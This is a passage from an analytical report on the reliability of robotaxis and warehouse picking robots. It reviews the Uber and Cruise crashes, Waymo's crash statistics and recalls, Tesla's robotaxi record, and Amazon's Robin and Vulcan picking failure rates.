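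The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and was looking down towards a phone for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named this distraction the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. After the crash it closed its Arizona test programme, and in December 2020 it sold the self-driving unit to Aurora, the company Urmson had co-founded.

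### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise's crash on 2 October 2023 is a better example of the long tail. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then pulled away with her trapped underneath.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two outside investigations of a crash in which a robotaxi hit a woman after a Nissan had struck her. The robotaxi had been tracking her for more than 30 seconds. When it was 4.8 seconds from hitting her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan already showed that they might collide, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users. It began to lose track of her after the Nissan struck her. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, and braking immediately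 would have avoided her completely. The software sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane, and the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

What followed depended on the kind of collision the software detected. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car would stay put after some collisions and pull over out of traffic after others. In this case, the error developed in four steps:

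1. The software classified the impact as a blow to the side, for which it chose to pull over.
2. An error in the car's map added to the problem. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognise this.
3. The car set off about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, before any remote worker had connected, and dragged the woman at up to 7.7 mph.
4. Her body made a wheel spin. The software detected the abnormal motion and brought the car to a halt after about 20 feet. Without that, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

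A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not classify or track them after the impact. As in Tempe, investigators found no broken component; the design was inadequate for the situation.

Cruise estimated that its software could cause another such collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven just over five million miles, so its estimate implies a 5% to 39% chance of such a collision by then. More test driving at that scale would probably not have exposed a flaw this rare. Crash statistics might not have exposed it either, because it would have added only one to ten injuries per 100 million miles, compared with 77 for human drivers.

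The pullover, which engineers had added to reduce one risk, created a new one. A rule that the car must stay still after any suspected contact with a person, until somebody has checked, would have covered this case and many others, even if Cruise had never anticipated a hit-and-run that throws a pedestrian under a car. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before it moved. However, stationary cars block traffic, and San Francisco officials had already complained that Cruise's cars caused congestion and got in the way of emergency crews.

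Cruise then made matters much worse in its dealings with officials. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation is included in a filing (Cruise, 2024), found that more than 100 employees had received word of the dragging before Cruise briefed officials the next day. Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging. They planned to let a video show it, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. The lawyers found no intent to mislead, but called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report contained nothing about GM's internal discussions.

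Cruise had been ahead of Waymo by some measures, driving 63% of California's driverless test miles in the year to November 2023 against Waymo's 36%, according to Claims Journal's *Driverless Cars Covered 5x More Test Miles in California in 2023* (2024). After the crash, it stopped all driving. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned as chief executive, Cruise dismissed nine executives and lost 24% of its staff, and the federal justice department and the securities regulator opened inquiries.

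GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after investors had put in more than $10 billion since 2016 (GM, 2024; Rivard, 2024, *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise*). GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and expected to save over $1 billion a year. Cruise had lost a year of service and its lead over competitors because of the crash, so GM's financial reasons are hard to separate from the failure. Still, Cruise might have survived the same software error if it had disclosed the dragging at once.

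### How did Waymo get from demonstrations to a service?

By early 2018, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, was saying that the company had moved on from research to "operations and deployment". Waymo didn't open rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public until October 2020, in part of the Phoenix suburbs, more than 11 years after the project began at Google.

Around the launch, Waymo published its record from 6.1 million miles in that operating domain, driven both with and without trained operators. An average American would take over 500 years to drive that far, but it was only about 2% of the distance that Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths requires. Waymo therefore had to use minor collisions, and simulations of what would have happened if operators had not taken over, to judge whether the cars were ready.

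Cruise followed in San Francisco, offering driverless rides from September 2021 and charging for them from June 2022. Cruise reported that its cars carried nearly 26,000 passengers that year. Waymo expanded more slowly at first but kept going, and by October 2024 it operated in four US cities and was about to start in two more.

### Which delays came from reliability?

Human drivers and monitors are expensive, so a company that keeps one in the car where the law does not require it probably doubts that its cars are reliable enough, or can't yet show that they are.

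In Arizona, the clearest case, the NTSB criticised the state for overseeing driverless testing too little, so regulation was hardly holding Waymo back. Waymo also had a rich parent company and chose suburbs with wide roads and dry weather. Yet it did not open its driverless service to the public until three years after Brin's five-year forecast had expired. Reliability, including the work of proving it, is the best explanation for most of that delay. It is also the best explanation for Tesla's monitors in Austin at the end of 2025, because Texas did not require them. Jacobs, however, attributes Tesla's human drivers in the Bay Area to California's rules.

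Regulation slowed companies in California. The state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). To carry paying passengers, companies also needed permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issued its first deployment permits in February 2022, according to its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. Cruise gave free driverless rides for nine months, which suggests that permits delayed its business by months. Permits can't account for the three years by which Cruise missed its 2019 target, because it still had safety drivers in its cars for most of that time.

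Cost matters more once a driverless service works, and expensive cars give a company a reason to expand slowly even if they drive perfectly. Stratechery cites a reported cost of $200,000 for each of Waymo's San Francisco cars in 2024. If a car lasts five years and gives 20 rides a day, that is about $5.50 per ride before electricity, cleaning, repairs or staff. At the $30,000 Musk promised for Tesla's robotaxi, it would be about 80 cents.

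Mapping also affects expansion more than it affects the first launch. Uber's software could drive only on routes its staff had mapped in advance, such as the 11.2-mile loop on which Herzberg died. A company that works this way has to map each new city and keep the maps current. Cruise's map error shows that mapping can become a reliability problem too.

Some forecasts failed partly because companies changed their plans. In 2012 Google planned to work with carmakers on self-driving cars, but its project became Waymo, which runs taxis. GM left the taxi business and turned to driver assistance for private cars. Tesla set itself a harder task than Waymo by aiming for a cheap car that could drive almost anywhere using only cameras. Musk's missed dates partly reflect that choice, so they are weak evidence of how long a more limited service had to take.

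Reliability explains most of the delay until October 2020. The causes are harder to separate for the four years in which Waymo grew from one set of suburbs to four cities, because a denser city required more reliable software as well as new permits, maps and cars.

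## How reliable are driverless cars now, and what still goes wrong?

Waymo's driverless cars now have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers do. But in November 2026 California banned them from its freeways because they kept entering construction zones where people were working.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas. Waymo compares their crashes with the number human drivers would probably have had over the same distance in the same places. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (55 fewer), 82% fewer that set off an airbag (357 fewer) and 82% fewer that injured anyone (841 fewer).

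The 95% figure is based on only about three crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, allowing for chance alone. The figure for all injuries is much more precise because it is based on about 180 crashes.

| Area | Rider-only miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
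| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate, between about 0.5 and 0.9 per million miles, varies much less between cities than the human benchmark, which is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's rate is therefore a better starting point for estimating crashes in a new city than its average percentage reduction from the benchmark.

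The improvement also depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and these now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Another driver probably hit the Waymo in most of them, because Streetsblog USA (2026) reports on an independent study in which Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

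Raw accident counts can misleadingly suggest that driverless cars are becoming less reliable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

### How does Waymo build the human benchmark?

Waymo calculates a crash rate for human drivers by dividing the number of crashed passenger vehicles in police records by the estimated miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways from both the human figures and its own because it has driven too few miles on them. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes.

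Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for all injuries to account for crashes that people don't report to the police. These make up about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's reduction would only fall from 82% to 74%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbags have no such correction, so those comparisons probably understate Waymo's reductions slightly.

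For its own cars, Waymo counts a crash if anyone was hurt, inside or outside the car, regardless of who was at fault. This includes many crashes that a better driver could not have avoided, such as being hit while waiting at a red light. But it also means Waymo can't leave out a crash in which its car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind. The count excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, as police data do for human drivers, so it would miss a crash in which a stalled robotaxi causes two other cars to collide.

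The benchmark still doesn't adjust for the time of day, and neither Waymo's data nor the benchmark includes much driving in snow. Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Empty trips can't explain most of the reduction, because airbag crashes fell by the same 82% and a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

### An outside check

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers, covering crashes from 2021 to 2024. Driverless-car companies have to report even minor contacts, which human drivers often leave unreported, so the researchers first had to make the two sets of data comparable.

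They removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. That left 736 crashes from several companies, and they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted a crash if it set off an airbag, but not if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. By this standard, 22% of the crashes would have been reported, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver.

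Waymo had driven about 50 million miles without a driver in that period. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Because Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 76%. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to exclude adds some uncertainty, but even if they had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they kept, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human one.

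IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. In San Francisco, however, IIHS found only 35% fewer reportable crashes of all kinds, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two measures cover different crashes, and Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain San Francisco's weak result. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about Waymo's 90% figure.

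IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% above that of human drivers, but the sample was small because Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024. Waymo's later record, with 84% fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles, suggests that the 4% figure was mostly noise.

IIHS did the analysis independently, but the crash reports and mileage came from Waymo. IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other company because none publishes the driverless mileage it needed. The data also end before Waymo opened freeway rides in 2025 and cover less than a fifth of the distance Waymo has now driven.

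### What do critics say about the comparison?

Streetsblog USA argues that the average human driver is far too low a bar. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, as TechSpot also notes, and a machine shouldn't get credit for being sober. If such drivers caused half of all human injury crashes while driving hardly any of the miles, excluding them would halve the benchmark, and Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than the remaining drivers. Waymo compares its software with an alert, sober driver in simulation, but it can't do so with road data because nobody records how many miles people drive while alert and sober.

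Waymo's cars are newer than most, but their age explains very little of their safety advantage. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million driverless miles, found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and 92% fewer than cars in general.

Koopman's warning that any software update could invalidate earlier experience is harder to answer. Waymo tests each release separately, but an update in August 2025 still introduced a dangerous fault. The fault caused no collisions, so it could not have shown up in the pooled crash figures.

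### School buses

Drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm because children may be about to cross the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for one, then drove past while the arm was still out.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. A long-standing feature moved its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the way.

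Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. The company recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, by which time it knew of 12 citations linked to the fault. Because Waymo owns the cars and updates their software itself, such a recall is mainly a legal record of the defect.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district recorded five more violations in November, after the update, although Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

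A later case in Austin had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent the worker a query about whether the bus had active signals, the worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, a reminder that human drivers set a low standard here.

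In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the violations had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, the car set off while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Its cars drive four million miles a week, so that suggests a real improvement, although schools were closed for part of that time.

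### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

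Waymo stopped freeway driving in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles for an update. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, prioritised avoiding those zones over other freeway hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

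The problem returned in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

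California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway service in other states too. On 19 November it filed another recall, which covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall.

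None of these incidents caused a reported collision or injury, but that is weak evidence of safety. The spring and autumn filings describe 24 entries into the zones. By the rule for flawless trials, that many entries without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to 12% per entry. Even that limit is uncertain, because many of the cars entered the same zones on the same day.

Closures are an even bigger problem for driverless trucks, which can't switch to city streets as Waymo's taxis did. Aurora, which has been testing trucks in Texas since 2025, will also face closures if it expands to California. ABC7 News reports in *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) that the state has now approved tests of heavy driverless vehicles.

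### Floods, police signals and a child near a school

Waymo recalled its fleet in May 2026 because its cars could drive into flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that on faster roads a car could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable, slow down, and still drive into it. While it worked on a permanent fix, Waymo updated its maps and tightened its weather limits. All the cars had these changes by 20 April, but CBS News reports that Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

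Another fault did lead to a crash on 8 May 2026, at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled, but according to AutoSpies, passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind an obstruction.

A human driver would normally remember the instruction. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it discarded its record of Elaine Herzberg's movement whenever it reclassified her. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed this recall on the same day as the one for closed freeway lanes.

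Federal investigators are also examining a crash on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA opened the investigation without a recall or a finding that the software was defective, so it is not yet clear whether to count the crash among the other failures.

### Do these failures fit the long-tail account?

A single mistake around a school bus, a flood or a lane closure could kill a child, a passenger or a road worker. Other failures mainly get in people's way. Waymo's cars stopped working during a power cut in San Francisco and disrupted traffic around the city's Fourth of July fireworks. Such failures can still become dangerous if a stationary car blocks an ambulance.

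Most of the dangerous failures happened in common situations, such as school buses stopping and road crews closing freeway lanes. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, it thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Under the simple long-tail model, a fleet that size would have met such situations long before and learned to handle them.

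The same situation can take many forms. A sign on a ramp, a row of cones or a line of patrol cars can all mean that a lane is closed. Waymo blamed the autumn incidents on "unusual circumstances". The long-tail explanation fits well if the June update fixed the layouts from the spring and the cars then failed on new ones. If they failed on the same layouts, the update was inadequate. Waymo could show which happened by publishing how many of the autumn incidents repeated an earlier pattern.

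Conflicts between rules explain several failures better than the rarity of the situations does. The school-bus fault came from a rule against blocking buses, and some cars entered construction zones to avoid other hazards. Cruise's car dragged a woman because of a rule about clearing the road after a crash. Each rule made sense by itself, but every rule engineers add creates more combinations to test, and an update can break one that used to work, as it did in August 2025.

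The incidents also cluster, because all the cars run similar software. The 13 incidents listed for the spring fell on only three days, so the incident count overstates the number of separate problems.

The record supports a modest version of the third premise of the reliability argument. Waymo has eliminated most ordinary crashes, but the remaining failures are varied, and some have persisted after a first fix. These failures haven't kept its cars off city streets, but they have taken them off freeways, six years after the public service began on surface streets.

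### How does Tesla compare?

Tesla's record is much shorter. Jacobs reported in 2025 that its Austin robotaxis, which still had safety monitors inside, were crashing more often than human drivers. Such comparisons call for care, because only 22% of the reports examined in the IIHS study described a crash that a person would normally report. Counting every minor contact can therefore make a fleet look several times worse than it is.

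Tesla dates its driverless record from 22 January 2026. In July, it claimed 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). That distance was too short to show much. At the human crash rate Tesla later estimated, human drivers would have had about 1.1 injury crashes over the same distance, and a fleet no better than them would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

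Tesla's Robotaxis had driven a million unsupervised miles by early September, as Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, and 3.1 million by 18 October. Tesla again reported that its cars had injured nobody. It estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. If both figures counted the same kinds of crash, a fleet with the same injury-crash rate as human drivers would have about a one-in-9,000 chance of injuring nobody.

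However, Tesla's count of zero includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* describes a crash that Tesla left out. Another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a stopped robotaxi, and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. Tesla was almost certainly not to blame, but the crash would have counted as an injury crash under Waymo's rule.

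Even if Tesla's cars truly had no injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, that would not show they are as safe as Waymo's. A fleet with Waymo's injury crash rate would average about two over that distance, with a 12% chance of none. The distance is far too short to compare serious-injury crashes, since even human drivers in Austin would have only about one every six million miles. Tesla's cars also drove in a narrower range of conditions, with no freeway driving in the driverless service.

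Crash reports add little evidence about reliability. The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, began carrying the public in Austin in September 2026. By November, federal records listed eight Cybercab crashes. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* divides them into two groups of four.

The first four happened in the Austin robotaxi service, at 5 mph or less, and injured nobody. In two of them, another vehicle hit a stationary Cybercab. In the other two, a Cybercab with a safety monitor drove into a water-filled pothole, and one carrying a passenger crossed a raised edge and a sidewalk before dropping off the kerb. These last two were minor, but the car was at fault, and the same mistakes at higher speed could hurt someone.

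The other four crashes involved prototypes with steering wheels and test drivers. In one, a prototype hit a passenger car at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway. Two others caused minor injuries, one of which needed hospital treatment. Tesla redacted its descriptions of all four as confidential. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* notes that outsiders therefore can't tell who was at fault or what the software was doing. They also can't tell whether a test driver prevented a worse crash.

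The federal records now contain 43 crash reports from Tesla's robotaxi service, up from 22 in July. The median speed just before the crash was 1 mph. Dividing 43 by Tesla's driverless mileage would give the wrong crash rate, because some of the reports involve cars with safety monitors, whose miles are not included in that total.

On 2 December, Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't say whether this included supervised driving. The figure could be driverless mileage alone, since that total had tripled in the six weeks to 18 October and would have reached 10 million if it had tripled again by the announcement. To make the figure useful, Tesla would have to publish mileage with and without monitors separately, count injuries regardless of which vehicle made contact first,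 and release the crash descriptions it now withholds.

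## Why did robot picking take years to move from demonstrations to warehouses?

A picking robot finds one item in a mixed bin, grips it, lifts it clear and puts it down somewhere else. People still do nearly all of the world's warehouse picking, although by the reliability argument, picking robots should have reached everyday use long before driverless taxis did. They usually work where people don't enter, so their failures lose money but don't kill anyone, and they can often try again.

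### How does a pick fail?

| Failure | Can the robot try again? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No safe grasp found | Often, once it has moved other items out of the way | A delay, or a person's time |
| Missed grasp, item still in reach | Yes | A few seconds |
| Item not recognised | Sometimes, from another angle | A delay, or a person's time |
| Two items at once | Yes, if it notices before letting go | Otherwise a wrong order or a wrong stock record |
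| Item dropped out of reach | No | A person has to fetch it |
| Jam | Rarely | The line stops until a person clears it |
| Damage | No | The item |

*Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) reports rates for three of these failures on Amazon's parcel-handling arms in test cells. In a million picks with the existing software, the arms found no workable grasp 4.5% of the time, failed to deliver the package 2.2% of the time and lifted more than one package 0.8% of the time. In another million picks, new software cut failed deliveries to 1.8% but slightly increased multiple picks, perhaps because a better grip also lifts a neighbouring package.

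If a robot misses a package and it stays on the conveyor or falls back onto it, the robot can simply try again. If the package lands elsewhere, a person has to deal with it, and it may block the robot in the meantime. This difference greatly affects the success rate a robot needs to break even. The picking robot in the earlier break-even example cost 2 cents per attempt and replaced work worth 3.3 cents. If every miss required only another attempt, that robot would break even with a first-try success rate of 60%.

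Loose products are harder to pick than parcels. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) describes products that Amazon's robots have to handle, such as plush toys that deform, transparent containers, heavy round bottles of protein powder, and boxes that spring open if lifted by the wrong face. New products also arrive all the time, so engineers can't prepare for each one.

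### What did people expect?

Picking robots sped up quickly in the late 2010s. MIT Technology Review's *This is the most dexterous robot ever created* (2018) put the best robots in a recent Amazon contest at 70 to 95 picks an hour, compared with 400 to 600 for people. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had a machine that reached 200 to 300, and he expected robots to match or beat people within five years. By early 2020, according to VentureBeat (2020), the start-up XYZ Robotics claimed 900 picks an hour, and Peter Chen, chief executive of its competitor Covariant, spoke of rates as high as 1,200. These rates were for different objects and conditions, but anyone who extended the trend would have expected robots in most warehouses within a few years.

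| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ken Goldberg, March 2018 | Robots match or beat human picks per hour within five years | March 2023 | Vendors claimed this by 2020, but few warehouses used the robots |
| Scott Anderson, Amazon Robotics, May 2019 | Full automation of a single picked order is at least ten years away | 2029 or later | Not yet due |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, June 2019 | Grasping is solved within ten years | June 2029 | Not yet due |
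| Interact Analysis, about 2023 | Just over 50,000 picking robots shipped a year by 2030 | 2030 | The firm has since lowered its forecast |
| Amazon's plan, May 2025 | Its Vulcan robot reaches more sites in 2026 | 2026 | Postponed to 2027 |

Taipei Times (2019) reported that Bezos expected commercial robots to grasp as reliably as people within ten years. Anderson, who ran the warehouse side of Amazon's robotics, spoke within a few weeks of Bezos and gave ten years as a minimum. BusinessWorld's *Amazon dismisses that automation will eliminate all its warehouse jobs* reports that he described the difficulty as picking one product from a bin without damaging others or taking several at once.

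Goldberg's forecast came true by the vendors' figures, but mean picks per hour was the wrong quantity to forecast. It is attempts per hour multiplied by the success rate, so a robot that makes 1,000 attempts an hour and succeeds in 80% of them scores 800. That is well above the human range, but somebody still has to deal with 200 failures an hour.

Chen told VentureBeat that picks per hour was a "retired" measure, comparing it to driving down a block on a sunny day, and that Covariant counted human interventions per hour instead. That measure is close to the disengagement rate for cars, and a company can make its figure look better in much the same way, by choosing easy items. Lael Odhner, co-founder of the competitor RightHand Robotics, replied that customers pay per item, so speed and the share of the stock a robot can handle still matter.

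### Why was 95% a research success and a poor product?

Dex-Net 4.0, which Jeff Mahler, Goldberg and colleagues published in 2019, was among the best picking systems of its time. According to Berkeley Automation, the laboratory behind it, the robot cleared bins of up to 25 unfamiliar objects with over 95% reliability, at more than 300 picks an hour. It learned entirely from 5 million simulated images and grasps. It could choose between a suction cup and a pair of jaws because each fails on some objects. Mahler explains in CITRIS's *New Ambidextrous Robot May Redefine The Warehouse* that a suction cup can't form a seal on clothing, and jaws can't reach both sides of some tools and toys.

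Researchers saw the robot's success on unfamiliar objects as the main achievement, but a warehouse manager would have noticed its failures. At 300 successful picks an hour and 95% reliability, it would fail about 16 times an hour. It would clear a bin of 25 objects without a miss only 28% of the time, so it depended on second attempts. It failed every time on some objects, such as a cube that Goldberg's group designed to make it fail.

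The robot was also too slow. At the $12 an hour used in the break-even example, a robot that never fails has to pick 360 items an hour to match the worker. This one picked 300, so it would not have paid off even with a perfect success rate.

Competitors also struggled to handle varied items. In 2019 the robot maker ABB invited 20 companies to a test with 26 everyday items, including apples, toys and bottles. Only Covariant completed every task at close to human speed. The next year, Covariant claimed over 99% accuracy on about 10,000 items.

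### Robin: millions of parcels a day at 98%

Amazon's first large success was with parcels. Its Robin arms lift packages one at a time from a pile on a conveyor and place each on a small wheeled robot, which carries it to the right drop point. Each arm has eight suction cups that it can switch on separately.

Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, describe how Robin chooses what to pick:

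1. Software separates the camera image into packages and measures each one, including its height, how flat its surface is and how well the suction cups would line up with it.
2. A model made of many small decision trees estimates the chance that each possible grasp will hold. It learned from about 395,000 past picks, with extra failures added because failures were rare.
3. The arm tries the most promising grasp that it can reach without a collision.

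Taking the easy packages first also uncovers the harder ones. In a test of about 180,000 picks, the model raised the success rate from 95.0% to 96.2%, which cut failures by 24%. Many of the failures it couldn't predict came from worn suction cups, a maintenance problem that parcel images don't show.

Amazon then used the method for more than 200 million packages, with a reported success rate of 98%, less than two nines (99%). At that rate, about 100,000 picks would fail on a peak day of 5 million packages. Separate tests across the fleet, with more than a million picks for each method, found success rates of only 91% to 94%, possibly because they covered different sites or counted failures differently. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fleet had handled over 2 billion packages by September 2023.

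Robin is therefore good evidence that a warehouse robot doesn't need a 99.9% success rate on every attempt. It also shows how slowly reliability improves. The 2025 reduction in missed picks, from 2.2% to 1.8%, is useful across millions of parcels, but Amazon would need about eleven successive reductions of the same proportion to cut the miss rate tenfold.

### Vulcan: what Amazon's own failure figures show

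Vulcan handles loose products, which Amazon stores in fabric shelving units called pods. Elastic bands across each compartment stop things falling out. One version of the robot stows new stock in the pods and another picks ordered items out of them. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the stowing version from a working warehouse, where human observers checked the outcome of 100,000 consecutive attempts.

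One machine pulls the elastic bands aside. The stowing arm then slides a thin metal plank into the compartment to push the contents together, and small conveyor belts in its gripper feed the new item into the gap. If there is already enough room, the arm inserts the item directly.

| Outcome | All attempts | Direct insertion or stacking | After pushing items aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
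| Not stowed, but item kept safely | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Defect | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

Most defects were items that fell on the floor (3.8% of attempts). The robots damaged items in 0.24% of attempts, and the remaining defects were problems such as an item sticking out of its compartment. The robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, so they dropped about ten items an hour and damaged about one every hour and a half. Hudson and colleagues accept that the business can tolerate only very low levels of damage.

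The 9.3% are the harmless failures, after which the robot returns the item to a rack and tries again later. If it could keep retrying until each item ended in a success or a defect, its success rate would rise to at most 94.7%. If only damage counted as failure, because nobody can put it right, the limit would be 99.7%. The robot's maker could therefore report a success rate of 86%, 95% or nearly 100%, depending on what it counts as a failure.

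Whether a failure is harmless often depends on whether the robot detects it in time. Sensors compare the gap the robot has made with the item's width and detect when the gripper's belts stall. These checks work poorly on thin or soft items. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a compartment, bent downwards and slid to the floor without the robot detecting a problem.

Some drops resulted from a deliberate choice to favor speed. The bands failed to open fully on 4.8% of stows, and the robot went ahead anyway because 60% of those attempts still succeeded and took only a few extra seconds. Half-open bands can fling items back out, and they caused about a fifth of all drops. Hudson and colleagues say this has to change before the system expands.

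At the time of the paper, the robots had made just over 500,000 stows. Amazon's workers make more than 14 billion a year, so they match that total in under 20 minutes.

### How good is the evidence for 99%?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rates this kind of picking as ready for production and estimates that such deployments are over 99% reliable, possibly 99.9%. Its examples are Vulcan and Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers in warehouses such as Gap's. Stretch appears to work faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to each container.

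The figure comes from interviews with roboticists, with no trial count or definition of failure, and its two ends differ by a factor of ten. It also conflicts with Amazon's measurements, unless the roboticists meant the share of items that end up in the right place undamaged after retries and human help. Vulcan may have improved since its 2025 results, and boxes should be easier to handle than loose goods. But 99% is best treated as informed opinion, not as evidence that picking robots have gained a certain number of nines of reliability.

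### How did robots become good enough to use?

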